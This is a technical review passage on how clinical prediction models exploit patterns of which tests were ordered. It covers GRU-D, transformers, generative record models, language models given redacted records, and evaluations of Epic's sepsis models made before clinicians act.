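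Zhu and colleagues argue that using a stream of events avoids artificial patterns from data preparation. It does remove the patterns created by filling in missing values, but every event is in the stream because someone recorded it, so the pattern of which tests clinicians ordered remains. A model can arguably use that pattern more easily than in a grid, since each event's presence and time stamp are part of the input.

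Transformers are the usual networks for these streams. A transformer splits a record into items called tokens and uses a mechanism called attention to calculate how much each token should contribute to the representation of the others. Some transformers attach a time to every event, while others insert separate tokens for elapsed time. Zhu and colleagues describe a set of these tokens for intervals ranging from five minutes to more than six months. Both methods let the model distinguish a white cell count repeated after two hours from one repeated after a year, which was one of the most informative contrasts in the Boston study by Agniel and colleagues. Another approach is to write the events out as ordinary text for a language model. Researchers have also trained language models on records with the results redacted.

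Some event models ignore test results altogether. One family, temporal point processes, estimates the rate at which each type of event occurs. In a simplified form of the equation that Zhu and colleagues give, the rate of lactate tests at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_i \alpha_i\, g(t - t_i).$$

Here $\mu$ is a baseline rate, $t_i$ is the time of an earlier event, $\alpha_i$ is how much that event raises the rate, and $g$ makes the effect fade over time. When the events are laboratory orders, the equation models the measurement process. The model can learn, without using either result, that one lactate test makes another likely within hours.

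A flexible model can learn from absence in an event stream, since a stream with no lactate event differs from one that has one. *Bi-Axial Transformers* (DeVries, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) therefore seems to go too far in arguing that models which receive only recorded events cannot learn from informative missingness. The paper makes a better case that such learning is difficult in practice, because the stream has no token to show that nobody measured lactate at 3 am, and the model must infer this from the events that are there. Giving every empty cell its own token would require a lot of computation. In the paper's version of MIMIC-III, with 16 variables and up to 2,881 time points, one patient could need 46,096 tokens, and the computation for standard attention grows with the square of the number of tokens.

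### Recent designs with and without a mask

DeVries and colleagues' own model keeps the grid and includes the mask in each cell's representation. To reduce computation, it applies attention separately along the time and variable axes. It predicted sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, better than the models they compared it with, and was competitive at predicting death.

Park and Hong (2026), in *Missingness as Signal*, go further and give the mask its own stream. Their model turns each variable's history into an image of how it fluctuates over time. It turns the mask into a second image with the same layout, so each region of the first image has a matching region in the second that shows where values are missing. They tested the model on 6,215 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, using ten variables from the first 48 hours to predict death in hospital. Heart rate was missing for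 3.6% of hours and blood pH for 89.7%.

With filled-in values and no masking, the model's AUROC was 0.672. Blanking out the filled-in values raised it to 0.710, and adding the mask stream raised it to 0.723. The larger gain, from blanking, is hard to attribute because blanking both marks where values are missing and removes filled-in numbers that may be misleading. The gain from the mask stream is easier to attribute to the mask, but it is not much larger than the variation between training runs. The full model was also not significantly better than GRU-D, then eight years old, which scored 0.701. All these scores are low for the task, probably because the ten input variables leave out most of the record.

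By contrast, the model in *Learning Representations from Incomplete EHR Data with Dual-Masked Autoencoding* (Xiang, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) builds its representation of the patient from recorded values alone, without filled-in values or a mask. During an initial training phase, it hides some of the recorded values and learns to reconstruct them from the rest. It never tries to reconstruct values that nobody measured, because there is no correct answer to check against.

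This model predicted death in MIMIC-IV with an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.864 for an earlier transformer that marks missing entries explicitly, so good accuracy does not require an explicit mask. The pattern of test ordering may still have contributed, because each recorded value carries a code for its position in the table, and together these codes show which tests the patient had. Xiang and colleagues did not test how much the model relied on this information. The model's representations also separated types of intensive care admission, although it was not trained to do so. This separation could reflect differences in physiology, testing or both.

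### Models that learn to predict the next order

The models described so far learn to predict an outcome and use the ordering pattern if it helps, whereas generative models of health records learn to predict the record itself. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained a family of transformers on 115 billion events from 118 million patients. The data came from a database that pools records from 310 health systems and is run by Epic, a health-record software company. At each position in a patient's history, each model predicts the next event, such as a diagnosis, a medication order, a laboratory result or the passage of time.

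Suppose the next event is a lactate result. The model first has to predict that the event is a lactate and then predict its value, so the log loss splits into two parts:

$$-\log P(\text{test}, \text{result} \mid \text{history}) = -\log P(\text{test} \mid \text{history}) - \log P(\text{result} \mid \text{test}, \text{history}).$$

When a generative model is trained to predict a patient's next lactate measurement, its loss has one part for whether and when the test is ordered and another for the result. The model can lower the second part by learning about physiology, but to lower the first it has to learn clinicians' ordering habits. GRU-D, by contrast, could in principle ignore the mask that marks which values were measured if the mask were uninformative.

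*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version of the Epic model, which has 4.3 billion parameters and was trained on 172 million patients. It now has one token for the collection of a blood sample and further tokens for the result, placed at the time the result became available. The model can therefore use the fact that a doctor has sent a test while the result is still pending. The developers made this change partly to prevent the model from receiving results before they were available.

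Nagarathnam and colleagues also tested how well the model predicts which numerical laboratory tests staff will do during a hospital stay. They gave it adult patients' histories up to the start of the stay, plus the type of visit, the department and any recorded complaint. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which has a maximum of 1 and is high when a model lists most of the tests that staff did and few that they did not. The model scored 0.919 for hospital stays, up from 0.899 for its predecessor, but only 0.521 for office visits, up from 0.421. Hospital stays are probably easier because so much inpatient testing is routine. The new model is also larger and uses more kinds of data, so the improvement cannot be credited to the collection tokens alone.

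Ordering habits can affect a generative model's risk estimates through the past orders in a patient's history and through the new orders the model simulates. *EveryQuery* (2026) explains that such models simulate many possible futures for a patient and report the fraction in which the outcome occurs. To estimate the risk of death, Nagarathnam and colleagues generated 60 futures per patient. Each future can include tests, diagnoses and treatments, and every simulated event influences the ones after it. If the model has learned that repeated lactate tests tend to precede death, a future with several lactate tests becomes more likely to end in death.

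Choices about what counts as an event can also weaken the measurement pattern. The newer Epic model includes blood pressure but keeps only the latest reading in each six-hour window, so that vital signs do not crowd out other events. This discards most of the extra readings that a worried nurse might take. But the developers also add six-month time tokens after the last event for patients with no recorded death, so a long gap in the record becomes part of the sequence.

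*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* provides direct evidence that a generative model can learn how its data were collected. The model, Delphi-2M, was trained on the diagnoses of 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research study. The diagnoses came from hospitals, family doctors, registries and the participants' own reports, but not every source was available for every person. For diseases recorded only in hospital data, the model's predicted rates were on average ten times as high for people who already had another hospital diagnosis. For septicaemia, a severe blood infection diagnosed in hospital in 93% of cases, the predicted rate was eight times as high.

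Some of this difference is real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but the researchers concluded that some was an artefact of which participants had hospital data at all. The model had also learned much about disease. Its average AUROC was 0.67 on Danish registry data without retraining, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank.

### What sparsity adds

When most values are missing, the measurement pattern makes up more of a model's input. DeVries and colleagues report that 84% of the cells were empty in their version of the PhysioNet 2012 data, so a mask for that table has more than six entries for every real measurement. But the mask for a rarely done test is almost always 0, so it provides little information about most patients. Che and colleagues found that the share of missing values was usually more strongly correlated with death and diagnoses for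 commonly measured variables than for rarely measured ones.

Rare tests present a different problem because they give a model few results to learn from. In an invented dataset of 10,000 patients, doctors order a certain test for 100, of whom 20 die (20%), while 495 of the other 9,900 die (5%). This difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, so a model can learn that an order for the test signals a higher risk of death. Of the 50 tested patients with a high result, 13 die (26%), compared with seven of the 50 with a low result (14%). That difference may well reflect a real effect of whatever the test measures, but with only 100 results, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The model therefore has much weaker evidence about what the result means than about what the order means.

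Larger datasets reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. The newer Epic model omits numerical tests with fewer than 400,000 recorded events and non-numerical tests with fewer than 22,000. These cutoffs keep about 99.2% of all laboratory events, but the model receives neither the results of the excluded tests nor any record that a doctor ordered them.

Generative models also learn more from some patients than from others. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) examined this in MIMIC-IV, where the most common patient history length is around 100 tokens. Because the model is trained to predict every token, long histories supply most of the training data, and the typical token comes from a history of around 10,000 tokens. A patient with a history that long counts about 100 times as much in training as one with 100 tokens. Sicker patients tend to have longer records,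 so such a model learns mostly from the care of people whom clinicians already monitor closely.

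## How well models predict with the measured values removed

Researchers can find out how well the ordering pattern alone predicts outcomes by deleting the test results. For the man with a fever, they would keep the record that staff took his temperature at 22:10 and a white cell count at 23:05, but delete both readings. They then train a model on these records and compare it with a model trained on full records. In their work on GRU-D, Che and colleagues instead measured what the mask added when the model also had the test results.

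### Indicators alone in intensive care

Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016), in *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, ran an early version of this experiment on 10,401 stays in the intensive care unit of a Los Angeles children's hospital. They compared how well logistic regression, a simple feed-forward network and an LSTM (a recurrent network similar to the GRU) predicted which of 128 diagnoses doctors had given each child. The inputs were 13 variables in hourly steps, mostly vital signs, with a few others such as blood glucose and pH. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the diagnoses, when zeros replaced missing values.

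| Model | Indicators only | Values only | Values and indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.692 | 0.724 | 0.727 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.732 | 0.750 | 0.771 |
| LSTM | 0.783 | 0.813 | 0.825 |

The LSTM performed better without any measured values than either of the simpler models in the table did with all of them. The score depends on the model as well as the data, since the same indicators in the first column gave 0.692 with logistic regression and 0.783 with the LSTM. A model's score with the values removed is therefore a lower limit on what the pattern of missing data can predict.

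The paper also reports AUROCs that pool all the diagnoses, 0.841 for the LSTM with indicators only and 0.873 with all inputs. Pooling inflates these scores. A model that uses no information about the child and predicts each diagnosis at its average rate already scores 0.713, because it ranks common diagnoses above rare ones.

The results varied between diagnoses. For diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, the LSTM scored 0.991 from indicators alone and 1.000 from values alone, perhaps because staff check these children's glucose often. For developmental delay, the scores were 0.691 and 0.811. Many of the other comparisons are too noisy to interpret, since only a tenth of the stays were in the test set. For low blood sodium, the LSTM appeared to score higher from indicators (0.878) than from values (0.571), but the test set would have contained only about six such children,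 and sodium was not among the 13 variables.

The LSTM received data from the whole stay, and doctors recorded the diagnoses during or after it. Some of the pattern of measurements was therefore a consequence of the diagnosis. For example, staff measure glucose every hour when they already know that a child has ketoacidosis. Researchers would have to test a model on data recorded before clinicians act to learn whether it can anticipate a diagnosis.

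Sharafoddini and colleagues (2019), in *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, studied laboratory tests, which usually depend more on a doctor's decision than vital signs do. They recorded which of 36 common tests each of 32,618 MIMIC-III patients had on the first day of intensive care, and on the second and third days for those still there. Logistic regression using only which tests were done predicted death within 30 days of discharge with an AUROC of 0.684. A penalised logistic regression that also used the test results, with missing values filled in, reached 0.788 on the first day's data.

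The researchers concluded that knowing a test took place is sometimes enough to predict an outcome without the test's result. This seems too strong given the difference between 0.684 and 0.788, and indicators alone averaged only 0.602 across all the scenarios. There is better evidence that adding indicators to the results improves prediction, although the paper is inconsistent about how much. Its abstract gives a largest gain of 0.043, while the main text gives an average gain of 0.051 and a largest gain of 0.121.

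Indicators made up just under half of the predictors selected by the penalised regression on the first two days and at least 60% on the third. The researchers suggest this is because nearly everyone gets the same tests on the first day and doctors order more selectively afterwards. That is plausible, but the count is a poor measure of how much each indicator contributed, and the full model's accuracy fell over the same three days.

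The gap in accuracy between models given only the pattern of measurement and models given the full record also depends on how accuracy is measured. In *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data* (2025), random forests predicted 12-hour mortality from how often staff measured each variable and how much of it was missing. Their AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.85 from the values and 0.86 from both. The areas under the precision-recall curve were 0.10, 0.18 and 0.19 respectively, where random guessing would give 0.019. This second measure depends heavily on the share of flagged patients who die, and the pattern alone scored about half as high on it as the full model.

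A yes-or-no variable for whether anyone ordered laboratory tests can improve a model's predictions, even without the results. *Preserving Informative Presence* (2025) tested an early-warning model that used age and five vital signs. Adding this variable raised the AUROC from 0.831 to 0.849.

### Hospital bills as records without results

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, ran a much larger version of the experiment using hospital bills, which list what staff did but not what they found. For one heart attack patient, the first day's charges included two tests for troponin (a sign of heart damage), a lactate test, a chest X-ray, aspirin, heparin and a room with heart monitoring.

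The researchers call such entries *clinician-initiated data*, meaning data that exist because a clinician acted on a judgement. Examples are non-routine test orders, prescriptions, diagnoses and referrals. Test results and routine orders do not count. If a doctor orders a lactate test because a patient looks ill, the order is clinician-initiated but the lactate value is not.

Researchers trained neural networks on 42.9 million stays of more than one day at 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The inputs were demographic details, information available at admission and the charges from the first day. They compared the results with published scores for models that used the full records of 216,221 patients, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

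| Outcome | AUROC from charges | AUROC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call the difference modest, which is debatable for predicting death. Given one patient who died and one who survived, a model with an AUROC of 0.95 ranks the survivor as higher risk 5% of the time. The charges model did so 11% of the time.

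The bigger difficulty is that the two columns come from different patients in different hospitals, rather than from one set of records with and without the values. The full-record models had 24 hours of data, and their developers had tuned them to two hospitals. The charges model covered 973 hospitals, and its data stopped at midnight, so it had only half an hour of charges for a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm. But it had about 200 times as many cases to learn from. Some of these differences favour the full-record models and others favour the charges model, so we can't tell what the gap would have been for the same patients.

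The charges also don't isolate clinical judgement. A routine blood count looks the same on a bill as one ordered out of worry, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not tell which charges reflected expertise. Simpler models with only demographic and provider details captured most of the signal, so the 0.89 does not reflect orders alone. Bills also contain traces of the removed results. If a doctor starts heparin after a high troponin, the heparin stays in the record when the troponin value is deleted.

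Another finding from the same study suggests that the meaning of a charge depends on the illness. A model trained only on heart attack patients predicted outcomes for later heart attack patients better than the general model did, despite being trained on far fewer cases. An order for a troponin test may reveal a doctor's suspicion of a heart attack in a patient with vague symptoms, but it reveals little in someone already known to be having one.

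### Why a high score does not prove reliance

A model's score with the measured values removed shows how accurate predictions can be from the pattern of measurement alone. A model with the full record may not get its accuracy from that pattern, because the measured values may carry the same information.

The scores can't be divided into separate shares for the measured values and the pattern of missing data, because the information in the two overlaps. In the Los Angeles study, the LSTM's AUROC was 0.325 above chance with values and indicators, and 0.283 above chance with indicators alone, or 87% of the full margin. With values alone, it kept 96% of that margin. The overlap is probably larger than these figures suggest, since the filled-in zeros also reveal which values are missing.

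For log loss, we can write the total information about the outcome in two ways:

$$I(Y; X_{obs}, M) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; X_{obs} \mid M) = I(Y; X_{obs}) + I(Y; M \mid X_{obs}).$$

Deleting the measured values gives an estimate of $I(Y; M)$, the information about the outcome in the missingness pattern alone. This can be large even when the last term, the information the pattern adds to the values, is zero.

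At the invented hospital that orders lactate strictly by age, for example, models given the lactate indicator, the age group or both all have the same AUROC. Removing age from the full model's inputs and retraining it would not reduce accuracy, even if the full model had been using age and ignoring the indicator. We cannot tell from the scores of that hospital's patients which input the full model used.

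A model may also use the pattern of measurements even when that pattern alone gives a low score. For example, GRU-D uses the time since a measurement to determine how much weight to give an old value. This could improve its predictions even if the time gap predicted nothing by itself. Testing what a trained model relies on requires experiments on that model, such as changing the pattern in its inputs while holding the measured values fixed.

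### Redacting results for a language model

Chung, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MILM*, removed values to train a model as well as to test one. They wrote out the first 24 hours of each intensive care stay as text, giving the time, name and value of every laboratory test and the content of clinical notes. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, in two stages. In the first, they deleted every value and the text of every note, so the model had to predict the outcome from times and names alone. In the second, they continued training on the full records. They reasoned that because values and notes take up most of the text, a model trained on everything from the start might underuse the subtler signal in the timing.

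They compared this with a model fine-tuned only on full records. With nothing deleted at test time, the AUROCs were as follows.

| Database and task | Full records only | Redacted records, then full |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, death in hospital | 0.808 | 0.813 |
| MIMIC-IV, short stay | 0.782 | 0.788 |
| eICU, death in hospital | 0.711 | 0.725 |
| eICU, short stay | 0.650 | 0.661 |

The two-stage model was better each time, but the gains are about as large as the variation between training runs.

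The researchers then deleted the values from the test records. After the first stage of training, the model predicted substantially better from these records than either the original Qwen3-4B or the model fine-tuned only on full records. After the second stage, its AUROC on this test fell by at most 0.027, and for predicting death in MIMIC-IV it rose slightly.

The model fine-tuned only on full records did no better on redacted MIMIC-IV records than the original Qwen3-4B, which had no training on the task. The first-stage model showed that redacted records contain a pattern a model can learn, but ordinary training did not produce a model that could predict from that pattern alone. The model may have learned to rely on the values, or the unfamiliar format alone may have impaired its predictions, since its training included no records without values. Deleting values only at test time cannot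 separate these explanations. Training a new model on redacted records avoids the problem of unfamiliar format but provides less evidence about the model fine-tuned on full records.

The choice of patients probably made the pattern less informative than usual. For MIMIC-IV, Chung and colleagues kept only stays with at least 64 laboratory measurements and two to six radiology reports in the first 24 hours. This left 3,404 of the database's more than 94,000 stays for predicting death, and 26% of those 3,404 ended in death. Every patient in this group had many tests, so the model had little chance to learn how they differed from patients who had few.

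### Results that have not arrived yet

In everyday use, values can also be missing because results are not ready when the model runs. In the MIMIC-IV stays that Chung and colleagues used to predict death, the median delay between taking a sample and storing the result was about an hour for many tests, and radiology reports took more than three hours. When the model made its prediction at the 24-hour mark, an average of 3.3% of laboratory results and 13.5% of radiology reports were still pending.

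The researchers withheld these values and compared removing the whole entry with keeping its time and name, so that the model still had information that a test was under way. They could do this only in MIMIC-IV, because eICU does not store both times.

When Chung and colleagues gave the two-stage model every value, its AUROC for death in hospital was 0.813. It fell to 0.795 when they dropped pending entries but only to 0.803 when they included them, so showing that the tests existed recovered almost half of the loss. For short stays, including the pending entries lowered the AUROC from 0.776 to 0.771. Chung and colleagues suggest that the model had lost some of what it learned about timing in the first stage. For both outcomes, the difference between dropping and including pending entries is close to the variation between runs, so the benefit for predicting death is tentative.

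### Telling a language model that a test is missing

Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, kept the measured values and varied what they told a language model about the missing ones. They gave Qwen3 models of four sizes, none of them fine-tuned, the first 48 hours of measurements from 500 coronary care patients in MIMIC-IV. Each model had to estimate each patient's probability of dying in hospital.

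The researchers left missing tests out of the simplest prompt and marked them "Not measured" in the next. They then tried two instructions, one asking the model to consider why tests were missing and the other stating that a missing test meant the clinician thought the patient was stable. The table shows log loss, where lower is better. Predicting a 50% risk for every patient would score 0.693.

| Model size (parameters) | Left out | Marked | Asked to consider why | Told it means stability |
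|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1.069 | 1.047 | 0.878 | 0.836 |
| 8 billion | 0.618 | 0.633 | 0.609 | 0.507 |
| 14 billion | 0.533 | 0.534 | 0.568 | 0.426 |
| 32 billion | 0.595 | 0.572 | 0.644 | 0.489 |

Marking the missing tests made little difference to how well the models predicted, even though the marks contained useful information. Adding missing-test indicators to a logistic regression trained on the wider group of 2,699 patients lowered its log loss from 0.579 to 0.518. Asking the models to reason about the missing tests made the two largest models' predictions worse, and larger models tended to raise their risk estimates in response.

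Telling the models what the missing values meant improved predictions at every model size. Part of the improvement may have occurred because the instruction to treat missing values as reassuring lowered every patient's predicted risk, which would improve the log loss of a model that had been overestimating deaths. However, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the instruction tended to improve predictions for the same patients as adding missingness indicators to the logistic regression did. This makes a purely uniform shift less likely, though it does not show how much of the improvement came from using the pattern of missing values.

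The models could also learn something from examples. When the prompt included 50 other patients with their outcomes, marking missing tests lowered the smallest model's log loss from 0.836 to 0.602. The benefit was much smaller for the two mid-sized models, and the largest model did slightly worse with the marks.

An instruction of this kind is useful only to the extent that it assumes the right reason for the missing tests. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that a member of the public might enter only some of their blood test results into a chatbot. The gaps would then reflect what that person understood or chose to share, and treating them as a sign that a doctor was not concerned could be dangerous.

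### A model with no test results to remove

Delphi-2M, the model trained on UK Biobank diagnoses, never used laboratory results. Its inputs are mainly the ages at which people first received each diagnosis, along with sex and broad categories for body mass, smoking and drinking. The diagnoses are clinician-initiated data by Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues' definition. According to *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Delphi-2M generally predicted more accurately than an earlier model that used 67 biomarkers, such as blood measurements. But for diabetes, it predicted less accurately than a single blood test, HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months.

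A diagnosis often summarises test results that a doctor has already read, so a list of diagnoses contains far more medical information than a list of test orders. The comparison with 67 biomarkers therefore does not show that test results are unnecessary.

The Delphi-2M researchers also examined the trained model directly, by estimating how much each past diagnosis changed the predicted rate of every other disease. They grouped the diseases by whether most of their records came from hospitals, family doctors or participants. Diagnoses had more influence on the predicted rates of diseases in the same group. The researchers thought this pattern, like the higher predicted rates for people with hospital diagnoses, partly reflected real clusters of disease and partly gaps in the data sources.

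The study's data also contain no deaths before recruitment, because participants had to be alive to join, and most joined between the ages of 40 and 70. Recorded mortality therefore jumps from zero at recruitment, when staff recorded facts such as body mass and smoking. The researchers warn that a model can wrongly attribute this jump to whatever staff recorded that day.

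## Predictions that repeat what clinicians already suspect

A doctor suspects that a man with a fever has sepsis and orders a lactate test. A prediction model that has learned to associate lactate orders with sepsis then raises his risk score and sends the doctor an alert. The alert may well be correct, but the doctor gains little from it, having already suspected sepsis when ordering the test that raised the score.

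Standard accuracy measures do not detect this problem because they compare predictions only with outcomes, not with what clinicians already know. In a hypothetical hospital that admits 1,000 patients, 50 develop sepsis. Doctors suspect sepsis in 40 of the 50 and in 95 of the other 950, and they order a lactate only for the patients they suspect. A model whose only input is the lactate order would predict a risk of 30% for the 135 tested patients and about 1% for the rest. It would be well calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.85. But it would give the same low risk to all 865 untested patients, so it couldn't help anyone find the ten among them who have sepsis. It also couldn't separate the 40 true cases from the 95 false alarms among the tested patients.

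Let $R$ be the risk score and $C$ everything the clinician knows when the score appears. The model's accuracy reflects $I(Y; R)$, the information the score contains about the outcome, but the clinician can learn only $I(Y; R \mid C)$ from it. If the score depends only on orders that the clinician placed, then

$$I(Y; R \mid C) = 0 \quad \text{even when} \quad I(Y; R) > 0.$$

Doctors get interrupted and forget things, so a prediction that repeats what they already suspect may still be useful as a reminder, though much less useful than an early warning.

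### When sepsis officially begins

Sepsis models are meant to help staff start antibiotics and fluids sooner, so a useful alert has to come before staff would have acted anyway. This is hard to check because no single test marks the start of sepsis. Researchers apply a rule to the record afterwards, and the rules differ. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, compared three of these rules in 198,494 hospital visits in the north-eastern United States.

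| Definition | Main use | Start of sepsis | Median hours from arrival to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | Culture or antibiotics | 4.1 |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | Signs of inflammation together with organ dysfunction | 5.8 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | Earliest of culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 1.7 |

Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if clinicians took a culture (a laboratory test for microbes in blood or another body fluid) and gave antibiotics, and the patient's organ function worsened. The label therefore depends on a clinician having suspected infection, and a patient whose sepsis nobody treated is recorded as not having it.

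Clinicians often order tests or treatment before a patient meets the criteria for sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,766 hospital stays with sepsis at the University of Michigan, identified by a combination of the surveillance and SEP-1 criteria. In 84.8% of these stays, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. The median order came 55 minutes before that point for antibiotics, 46 minutes for blood cultures and 43 minutes for lactate tests.

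The delay may be much longer when measured from the time clinicians think treatment should start. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues showed 153 clinicians written summaries of eight real sepsis cases. On average, the clinicians recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Clinicians reading a case summary are probably more alert to sepsis than those looking after a full ward, so this figure may overstate how early they would act in practice.

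Developers sometimes move the label earlier to allow for the delay. According to *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, a widely used public dataset from a 2019 competition marks patients as positive from six hours before the estimated onset. If the seven-hour gap held for those patients too, a model that matched these labels perfectly would first raise the alarm an hour after the average clinician would have recommended antibiotics. By then the record might well contain the clinician's orders, and training would reward the model for using them.

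### The Epic Sepsis Model before clinicians act

The best-studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic released in 2018 and hundreds of US hospitals adopted. It is a penalised logistic regression, which means it uses a weighted sum of its inputs and is trained with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Its inputs include antibiotics. Although the model is far simpler than the recurrent networks and transformers described earlier, a positive weight on antibiotic orders is enough to make its score rise when a doctor already suspects infection and orders treatment.

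The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the developers of Epic's sepsis model labelled the onset of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, who helped evaluate the model at Michigan in 2021, pointed out that it had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

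That evaluation covered about 38,000 stays and found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Only 12% of patients who triggered an alert had sepsis during the rest of their stay. The alerts also added little to what doctors were already doing, according to figures in Healthcare Innovation. The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, but 660 of those received antibiotics before sepsis onset or within three hours of it. It missed the other 1,709, of whom 60% also got timely antibiotics. That leaves roughly 870 patients who did not get timely antibiotics, and the model flagged 183 of them, or about one in five.

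Epic disputed the study's conclusions, saying that its system had helped save thousands of lives and that the Michigan researchers had set a low threshold for alerts, which would produce more false alarms. The point about false alarms is reasonable, but the AUROC does not depend on a threshold, and the system would have missed even more cases at a higher one.

Kamran and colleagues then tested how accurate the model was when they used only scores from before clinicians had acted. They used 77,582 adult stays at the same hospital between 2018 and 2020, during which the model had scored patients every 20 minutes. They took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs. The last two columns of the table use the hospital's own alert threshold.

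| Scores counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before any sign of treatment, the model predicted sepsis no better than chance. Overall, 4.9% of the patients had sepsis, and an alert at that stage left a patient's probability of having it about the same.

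The fall from 0.87 to 0.62 is not strong evidence that the model copied clinicians. Patients who have met the criteria for sepsis are very ill, so a model that used only their physiology would also look better if its scores from after that point were included. The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is more relevant because it comes from removing scores that the model produced after staff had placed an order but before the patient met the criteria.

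The effect depended on which clinical order set the cutoff. When Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before a blood culture, the AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.61 for scores from before fluids. Doctors tend to order blood cultures when they strongly suspect an infection in the blood, and orders for fluids usually came later or not at all. The AUROC was 0.49 for scores from before the first diagnostic order (a culture or lactate) and 0.55 for scores from before the first treatment order.

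An earlier cut-off also gives the model less data. In patients with sepsis, the median number of laboratory and medication orders was 22 at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues tried two ways of separating the effect of having less data from the model's reliance on clinicians' suspicion. In one, they divided the patients into five groups by number of orders. The model did worse before treatment in all five groups, though the gap was smaller for patients with more orders.

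They also built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before any sign of treatment, compared with a drop of 0.15 for Epic's model. Earlier and scarcer data could therefore explain more than half of the Epic model's drop, and reliance on orders could plausibly explain the rest. This split is rough because the two models also differ in other ways. Nursing scores also contain some human judgement, so the comparison model was not purely physiological.

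Using each patient's highest score may have made both models look worse than they were. A patient who develops sepsis a few hours after admission has only a few hours of scores before the cut-off, while a patient who never develops it can have several days of scores, and so more chances of a high one. This could explain an AUROC slightly below 0.5. But even if the true figure were somewhat higher, it would be a poor result for a model meant to give early warning.

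### A newer model with different labels

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) reports that the company switched to the Sepsis-3 definition. The new model combines many decision trees, and hospitals adjust it using data from their own past patients.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They repeated the analysis with scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order.

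| Health system | AUROC before Sepsis-3 onset | AUROC before any of those orders |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 |

This result is much better than the first version's. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Correct alerts that preceded clinicians' first orders did so by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system.

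The figures leave out some of the patients who most needed an early warning. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count result yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Staff also saw the alerts during the study, so an alert could prompt them to order the culture and antibiotics that made the patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, although sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals introduced the new model.

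Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem with alerts by running the second version without showing its scores to staff. Its AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 and did not fall when they counted only scores from before cultures or intravenous antibiotics were ordered. They conclude that, unlike the first version, the model had no significant loss of performance before clinical recognition. The Sepsis-3 result is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because they already timed the onset of Sepsis-3 from the culture or antibiotics, so moving the cut-off to those orders could change very little. The AUROC did fall slightly for SEP-1, whose onset time doesn't depend on orders.

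The lactate result does not fit their conclusion either. With only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75, while the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The latter tends to rise when cases are more common, so this analysis probably covered a sicker group, perhaps mainly patients who had a lactate test at some point. Such patients are harder to tell apart, which could account for much of the drop in AUROC. An AUROC of 0.75 is still far better than chance, so the second version seems to find some cases early.

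The model could still be using subtler signs of clinicians' concern. Its inputs include drugs given, procedures and nursing assessments, and it accepts missing results without filling them in, so a decision tree can branch on whether a result exists. A worried nurse might take extra readings or ask for a blood count well before anyone orders a culture, and a cut-off at the culture order doesn't remove those earlier signs from the data.

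### Whether the alerts change care

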